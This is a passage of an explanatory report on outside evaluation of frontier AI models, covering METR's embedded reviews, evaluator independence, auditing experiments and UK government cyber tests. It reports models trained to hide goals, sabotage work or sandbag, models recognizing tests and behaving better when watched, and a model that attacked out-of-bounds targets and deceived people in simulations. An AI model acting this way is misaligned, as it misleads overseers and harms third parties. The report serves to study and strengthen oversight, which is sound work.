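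METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it, so two honest examiners with the same files could have reached different conclusions. Readers can compare the scores of released models themselves, but they cannot check the scores of internal models, the training data METR saw or how much weight it gave to each interview.

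Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot exercise on the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could state that, except where the text noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Questions about research speed are probably harder to discuss in public, because the evidence is information that competitors would like to have.

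METR's Ajeya Cotra, giving her own views, had argued for a different standard in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but argues that these scientists should see enough evidence to form their own views on difficult scientific questions. She also doubts that evaluators can do much "verifying" yet, because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She thinks evaluators would do better to investigate the major questions themselves and publish what they find.

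The claim "not yet by a factor of 2" is more precise than most of its kind, but it was still hard to settle. By Cotra's standard, the November assessment was a good investigation that was not fully published.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic changed its terms in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Under earlier arrangements, it had more control over what METR published. It could have vetoed the misalignment review but didn't, and it could edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 tests METR had run before METR approved the final text.

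Under the new terms, the six people from METR can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same basis as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But it can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes points out, so it could remove the evidence that would make an unwelcome conclusion convincing.

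Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. If several evaluators examine overlapping questions, it would be more awkward to drop one for being critical.

The writer SE Gyges thinks METR cannot do this job at all. In Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the objections concern METR's personal ties, size, money and lack of authority:

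- METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees.
- METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal.
- A $10 million grant to METR came from a program at the RAND Corporation. The program's funder, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the grant was meant for METR from the start but admits that this cannot be proved.
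- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

The point about size is hard to dispute. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, spent on one question at one company. The funding argument is weaker. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should be able to survive losing a $10 million grant, although some of the other donors may have similar connections.

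METR's published findings are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, in October that another part of Anthropic's case was far from adequate, and in November that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its host would probably have avoided at least one of these criticisms. But METR agreed each time with the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic, and none of its criticisms stopped a release. Nobody knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that publicly called one of its models too dangerous to use.

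Gyges is most convincing on authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR relies instead on being open about its arrangements. In the November work, for example, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information.

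As another protection, Cotra suggests that evaluators publish their evidence and methods so other scientists can identify the careless or overly friendly ones, whatever their motives or social ties. This seems a better safeguard than trying to find experts with no connections to such a small industry, but heavy redactions weaken it in the cases where outsiders have most reason to want it.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

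Insider access also depends on employees feeling free to speak. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

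The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

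The public cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorized. A company can reasonably restrict how employees share secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models.

Yet the dismissals could make interviews less informative even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who are unsure which conversations are allowed will probably say less, and an examiner may not notice, because a cautious employee can sound much like one who has no concerns. Clear written permission for named employees to answer an examiner's questions would help, as would a rule that any complaint about what they said goes to someone outside their management.

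### Few cases and one main evaluator

Almost all the comparisons of outside and inside readings come from one company, Anthropic, and one evaluator, METR. Anthropic invited METR in, gave it unflattering material and let it publish criticism. A developer with more to hide could refuse such access, so the gap between public reports and internal evidence may be larger elsewhere.

Even Anthropic chooses which outside evaluators get access to its models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company let METR test Mythos 5.1 before release but declined to let the UK AI Security Institute do so.

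Five agreements in a row are weaker evidence than they may seem. If a third of such reviews would overturn the company's conclusion, the chance of five in a row that did not would still be about 13%:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.13$$

This assumes that the reviews are independent, but they are not, because METR carried out all of them and they concern related models from the same company.

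There is no equivalent of the Gujarat engineers' pollution readings to show whether METR was right. METR knew more than the public and had less reason than Anthropic to be optimistic, but its conclusions about catastrophic risk are still judgements. If METR and Anthropic share a mistaken assumption about how dangerous models behave, giving METR more of Anthropic's documents may not reveal it.

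## Experiments on how much access an examiner needs

METR's reviews had no known answer to check the findings against. Researchers can create one by planting a flaw in a model, giving the model to examiners who don't know what the flaw is, and varying what the examiners may use. These experiments strongly support letting examiners retrain a model to measure its hidden abilities. They give weaker support for inspecting a model's internal activity, because well-designed questioning has often found as much or more. Access to the weights does not by itself solve two other problems. Models can often recognize a test, and the model tested may not be the one in use.

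### Finding a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model the secret goal of pleasing reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it not to reveal the goal. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the goal. The techniques included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026).

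Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, and a team that knows the answer cannot play again. Researchers can run AI agents through the game as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and a tool for searching its training data were key to finding the goal. An examiner with the weights but no training data would have lacked the search tool. Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, so the success rates may be too high.

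An examiner with good access can still fail by reading only a summary. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five models correctly.

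The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had produced incriminating transcripts, including explicit statements that they intended sabotage, but those transcripts got lost among thousands of others. A regulator who received only the summary would have missed two saboteurs, even though nobody had tried to mislead anyone.

This test was easy in one respect, because the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did. It also favored insiders, because the models misbehaved mostly on tasks like those Anthropic's staff do, and an outsider unfamiliar with such tasks might not have thought to try them.

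### Whether white-box tools still help

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 models with planted flaws. They planted each of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests, in four ways. They trained each model on either documents describing the behavior or conversations demonstrating it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behavior.

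| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, but they worked this well only when a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. Without those prompts, the tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because agents often ignored them. The honesty tool, which is white-box, made models report faults they did not have, and agents wasted time following up on these reports.

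White-box tools helped with some models. When researchers had planted the behavior with documents and used the weaker training against admitting it, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by three to four points. The hardest models had learned the behavior from demonstrations and received the stronger training. Agents found the behavior in these models only 22% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two points.

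These results depend on the quality of the tools as well as the type of access. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better honesty tool. An agent using it found 83% to 91% of the behaviors planted with documents, compared with 42% to 44% for an agent without it. The best black-box tool in the original study did about as well, at 83% to 87%. The investigating agent in that study was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of noisy internal data.

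A white-box tool can seem useful when better questions would have revealed the same thing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no useful explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An AI examiner saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Its average accuracy was:

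| The model's explanation | Ten decisions only | Plus the explanation | Plus the best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Misleading | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Asking the model for an explanation worked better than examining its internals when the explanation was truthful. When the explanation was misleading, using it was worse than ignoring it, and the best white-box tool, which estimates how much each part of the input affects the decision, added almost four points. Most other white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, added almost nothing. The best tool helped more when evidence was scarce, adding about ten points when there were only three decisions to go on and the explanation was missing or misleading.

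Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any white-box tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's decision in a new case $X$, $D$ the decisions the examiner has already seen, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the output of the tool. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ adds about the decision, given everything else the examiner has. If the examiner could already have worked out the decision from the examples and the explanation, $I$ is zero and looking inside is pointless. The trouble is that an examiner of a real model doesn't know in advance whether its explanations are truthful.

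### What retraining reveals

The general claim that examiners need more than prompts and outputs comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the strengths of black-box access, which gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, works for any type of model and carries fewer of the risks of deeper access. That paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and discusses when an examiner needs more.

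One case with a clear answer is when a developer says it has removed a dangerous ability. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) started with a small open model that scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. They used eight methods to make it "unlearn" this knowledge, producing 65 models. They then compared how much of the knowledge examiners could recover with prompts and with fine-tuning (a little further training).

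The method that best removed the knowledge while preserving other abilities lowered the score to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The most successful prompts raised it to only 28%, so a black-box examiner would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering with the model raised it to 66%. In 64 of the 65 models tested, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompting methods. In 60, it recovered at least as much as a separate prompting method that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team.

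The recovered score overstates what an ordinary user could get from a model whose weights stay private, but it is a useful warning of what people who steal the weights or write better prompts might get later. All the models came from one with eight billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier models, which are far larger.

Fine-tuning can also bring out hidden behavior. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that its method worked on all seven AuditBench models it was tried on. The researchers had screened 13 models and rejected the other six because they showed the planted behavior too rarely, or not clearly more often than an ordinary model. An examiner who finds no flaw in a model like those six may still have done the job properly.

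Retraining is better at recovering hidden ability than at proving that anything was hidden. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one can. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the three harmless ones odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the examiners. The examiners spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

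The examiners classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly, still slightly worse than chance.

If examiners missed half of all violations and accused every innocent company, the deterrence factor in Kaplow and Shavell's formula would be $1 - 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, meaning honest companies would be more likely to face punishment than dishonest ones. Five models are far too few to estimate such rates, but the result is a reason not to attach automatic penalties to this kind of finding.

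Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The improvement was weak evidence of sandbagging only because fine-tuning sometimes improved harmless models too. A regulator deciding what safeguards a model needs can use the higher score without determining why the first score was low. The European Commission's power to request "further appropriate technical means" of access would be much more useful for this purpose if it covered retraining.

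More access does not by itself reduce false alarms, and AI examiners may produce many of them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. But a program could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real features of the models that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not there.

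In a side test on two models without planted flaws, seeing the weights barely improved the examiner's description of how the models worked. These models have only 25 inputs, so an examiner can explore them thoroughly with queries. Nobody can do that with a language model, so the result does little to weaken Casper and colleagues' claim. The evidence supports their claim well for retraining, but less well for inspection with today's tools.

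Even examiners with only black-box access may need more than customers get. The best black-box tools in AuditBench require control over how the developer formats the conversation, which an ordinary chat window does not offer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that outside auditors generally had only black-box access to unreleased models at the time. A rule that guaranteed them "API access" without specifying this control could leave them with the tool that scored 35.5% instead of the one that scored 58%.

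### Models that recognize a test

Language models can often recognize a test without being designed to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognized the emissions test. This ability is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use.

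The researchers scored each model by how often it would rank a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but Anthropic has since replaced it, so current models may well do better.

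Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows whether it can tell, but not whether it considers this during a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects evidence on this. Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems in one coding test and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. In one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7, the model mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts. That figure is a lower bound on how often it recognized the test, since a model may do so without mentioning it.

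Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of real tasks, recognizes a share $r$ of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. The rate of misbehavior that testers measure is then

$$m \times (1 - r)$$

If the true rate is 2% and the model recognizes 26% of tests, testers will measure about 1.5%. If it recognizes 90%, they will measure 0.2%. Running more tests of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Tests can also overstate the rate, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

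Models may recognize the company's own tests, just as they may recognize an outsider's. Comparing results before and after safety training may not solve this problem. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organization, found that training against scheming reduced covert behavior but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing the test.

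But the company, unlike a black-box examiner, can look at real use and inside the model. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test recognition changed safety-related behavior. An examiner who can do this has some idea of how much a good result depends on test recognition. This seems a stronger argument for white-box access than the AuditBench results.

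The measurements are still rough. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in how test-like a real conversation seemed came from which model had written the responses. They also had to assume that models answered honestly when asked whether they were looking at a test. They recommend publishing a measure of how recognizable each test is alongside its results, which would at least let readers discount the most recognizable tests.

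### Testing the right model

An examiner's findings apply to the model a company uses only if the examiner tested that same model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies a commercial version of this problem, in which a provider advertises one model and secretly serves another, perhaps a cheaper one. Customers can't easily tell, because they see only the answers.

Statistical tests can compare a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Honest providers run the same model with different settings and hardware, which changes the answers slightly, so a test that is too sensitive would wrongly flag them all. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusts for these ordinary differences and then counts the answers that remain very unlikely under the trusted copy. It kept false alarms within its target for all 26 of the honest services tested that ran the model in the standard way. When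 a provider used another model for 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution with a few hundred requests, at a cost of cents.

Rarer substitution is much harder to catch. If a provider sent only one request in 1,000 to another model, an examiner who made 300 requests would have about a 26% chance of reaching the other model at least once.

These tests also require full access to a reference model, which an outside examiner of a frontier developer rarely has. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test in which the examiner compares the service with such a model. Access is easy if anyone can download the model, but for a closed model the developer would have to let the examiner keep or use a trusted copy, unless it could prove cryptographically which model ran.

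A match would still not reveal that staff were using a newer model. Examiners also often test a "helpful-only" version that the company never meant to release, in which case someone has to check the company's records to find out how that version relates to the ones in use. More generally, a developer can tune a system to look better to auditors than it is.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Natural flaws may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, fairly readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that emerged during ordinary training might be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues note that their models may have been unusually hard to catch because a team had trained them to fool examiners. A model that sandbagged without such training might reveal it in its written reasoning.

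The way researchers plant a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of Pando's models with a gentler method. The originals had scored about 14% lower than the base model on conversation, and their written reasoning had become much less natural. The logit lens, a white-box tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Damage to the original models may therefore partly explain why the logit lens did poorly in Pando.

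*The Model Organism Lottery* likewise found that the success of white-box tools depends strongly on how researchers trained the flaw into the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behavior carries over to naturally arising behavior. A regulator should therefore be cautious about using success rates from these benchmarks to estimate how likely an examiner is to catch a real problem.

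Planted flaws are more useful for checking the examiners. A regulator could give an examiner a model with a known flaw and a harmless one, without revealing the test, and learn something about both missed flaws and false alarms. An examiner who missed a crude planted flaw would have little basis for claiming to have ruled out subtle natural ones.

For natural flaws, the overlap between independent teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered. If one team finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four of these are the same, the estimated total is $10 \times 8 / 4 = 20$. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Teams with the same tools and access will tend to miss the same flaws, which would make the true total higher than the estimate.

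## What government testers have found

Government testers have mostly agreed with developers about how capable frontier models are. They have added more information about safeguards, where they found weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed, and about how far models exceed their instructions during hacking tests. It is much harder to tell whether companies usually act on outside findings, because they rarely disclose this publicly.

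### Four days with GPT-6.2 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-protected company network without human help. The test is a useful case because OpenAI had published its own rating of the same danger. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November 2026.

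The AI Security Institute had spent five months building the network, a simulation called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. In earlier simulations, the institute had deliberately left a weak point for models to find. It left none in this one, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so a model had to find its own way through.

The institute ran all the models with their cyber safeguards off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the accompanying technical paper, states in its abstract that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public use.

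| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price, so nearly all the effort went into building the network. The network was also out of date almost at once, because both Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it. A stronger model could improve only on their time and cost.

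According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute misconfigured the setup and gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively started like an intruder who already has a foothold.

More runs would not have corrected this. If the model's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time ($0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$), so the real rate on this network is probably higher than that. But every run had the same head start. Let $g$ be the chance that the model gains a foothold from outside and $s$ the chance that it succeeds once it has one. The chance of a complete attack from outside is

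$$g \times s$$

The test measured something close to $s$. If $s$ is 95% and $g$ is 30%, a complete attack would succeed about 29% of the time. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security team watching for intruders, so the test did not measure whether the model could avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the model fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing one test does not show the most a model can do.

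### Whether the test confirmed OpenAI's rating

OpenAI puts a model in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. On 17 November, OpenAI classified both GPT-6.2 models as Critical in their system card.

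The institute published its results two weeks later and said they supported the rating, particularly on novel attacks. The test therefore did not reveal a danger that OpenAI had hidden, but it gave readers a useful second opinion from a body that doesn't sell the model. That opinion is less useful if OpenAI already knew the institute's results when it settled on the rating, four days after testing ended.

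The setup error matters because the definition requires an "end-to-end" attack, and the models got help with the beginning. "Hardened" is also a matter of degree. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not successfully attack any fully hardened ones. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better defended than Zero Energy, or if the models succeeded on Zero Energy only because of the head start. Irregular also tested evading detection, which Zero Energy left out, and scored GPT-6 Astra at 52%, against 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

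Townsend's model of costly checking suggests that examiners should concentrate on reassuring claims. "Critical" was an alarming claim, while OpenAI's reassuring claim was that its safeguards made the models fit to release. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That cuts failures from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement if the test requests resemble what real attackers will try. Examiners cannot check the 91.5% figure by testing the model with its safeguards off.

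### From access to evidence

Several AI companies promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators into their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. The distinction between access and evidence is a good one, because an examiner can spend weeks with a model and learn nothing that would change anyone's estimate of the risk.

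Cotra doubts that companies' safety claims are precise enough to verify, and adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training taught it to game the benchmark.

Zero Energy avoided most of these problems. OpenAI had defined its threshold in terms specific enough to test, at least roughly. The test could also have produced the opposite result, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show, although Thesis9 notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The institute disclosed its setup error, so readers can discount the result. If it had reported only "12 out of 12", the number would have been more misleading, even though the institute had the same access.

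Four days of access produced evidence about only one ability, under artificial conditions. Testers would have learned very little from another month with the same network about whether the safeguards work or whether the model would attack someone without being told to.

### Models that exceeded their instructions

In September, before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the AI Security Institute tested whether the model would attack out-of-bounds targets when told only to complete a cybersecurity test. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and sometimes deceived people in the simulation.

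This finding is less flattering than one about raw ability. OpenAI described the same model as significantly more robust than its predecessors, meaning that users would find it harder to get the model to ignore its restrictions. Both can be true, because a model can resist malicious users better and still go further than an honest user wanted. Anyone who read only the robustness results could easily assume that the model had become safer in general.

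The institute again turned off safeguards, this time the classifiers designed to block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempted but not whether the classifiers would have stopped it. An AI system simulated the whole environment, and the model may have recognized that it was in a simulation.

The AI Security Institute had good reason to simulate everything. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's own tests. On 1 October, the institute published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. Direct access to a dangerous model creates its own risk, so a regulator that wants such access needs a safe place to test the model.

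### Weaknesses that developers fixed

Government testers have most clearly learned things developers did not know by trying to defeat safeguards. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites on a person's behalf. It found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on sites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

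The UK institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, first in ChatGPT Agent and later in GPT-5. By September it had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies, and training its classifiers further. The testers had access to helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, so they could see why an attack had failed and adjust the next one.

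Both governments' testers also examined the classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude models. One weakness they found led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards instead of patching the individual flaw.

Much of this comes from accounts the two companies published in September 2025, so even the evidence that outside testing works is partly self-reported. Companies have little reason to announce a weakness they couldn't fix. Still, these cases are more convincing than general assurances, such as the UK government's (2025) statement that the institute was helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before wide release.

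A fix also may not last. OpenAI says it retests GPT-6 Astra against methods that defeated earlier safeguards, which should catch old weaknesses that return. Outsiders can confirm this only if they get access again, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders the chance to reassess the risk.

### Waiting for an offer in Brussels

The UK institute has never had a legal right to test models, yet by the spring of 2026 it had seen far more than the European Commission. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April became the first model to complete one of the institute's simulated network attacks. It then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute could therefore conclude that the recent jump in hacking ability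 was not limited to one company's models, which a developer that tests only its own models cannot establish.

The European Commission depended on developers to offer it access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say whether the Commission had asked for it. The Commission had not decided who would use OpenAI's model, and Regnier gave no details of how it would keep the model secure.

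Since August the Commission has been able to demand a model, so it no longer depends on developers offering one, but practical difficulties remain. Specialists took five months to build the Zero Energy test. An agency that obtained GPT-6.2 Astra without a comparable test, or a safe place to run it, might learn less than the UK institute learned in four days by agreement.

### Whether companies respond

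A test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard published in November 2026, is the broadest attempt to find out how often somebody does. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

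Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. The researchers judged that 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

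The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%. They could document some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is not the share of findings that companies ignored. Suppose that companies fix a share $f$ of the problems and publicly credit the outside finding for a share $p$ of those fixes. The study can observe only

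$$f \times p \approx 0.14$$

If companies credit the report that prompted a fix half the time, they fix about 28% of the problems, but they may be fixing all of them if they give credit only one time in seven. Counting only attributed responses is strict, but otherwise the researchers would have had to guess which of a company's many changes came from which report.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which came too late for the study, shows how the study's method could miss a real response. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told *The Guardian* it had launched the model, after the institute tested it, with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for users who want broader access. The timing suggests a response to the test, but OpenAI may have planned the same measures anyway because of its own rating. The study's method would count this as no response unless OpenAI credited the institute's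 finding. CAISI's 2025 findings about ChatGPT Agent are much easier to classify because OpenAI named the tester and the fix.

The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and following up, like those in food, drugs, transport and finance. Such procedures can fail too, as Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings show, but the Federal Reserve at least had a list of what the bank had not fixed.

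### What stays out of view

Testers choose what to publish. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years, but the institute has not always named the models behind its results. According to Longterm Wiki, one early set of results identified the models only by color, so readers could compare the models but not tell which company to question about them.

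The US government has been more secretive about the models it reviews before release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the review framework under freedom-of-information law and sued to get it. It received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that almost nobody knew what the framework contained. The government also chooses which results to publish. As with unreported test runs, outsiders can't tell whether a published result is typical without knowing how many models the government has tested and what counts as passing.

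Companies have a large say over the terms and timing of testing. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before its release, and the institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. Those models may be the only ones shown breaking into the network because the institute has tested no others, so the results don't establish that they are the most dangerous. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose the nature of their access and the terms they worked under. Those disclosures would help readers judge what a tester had no chance to find.

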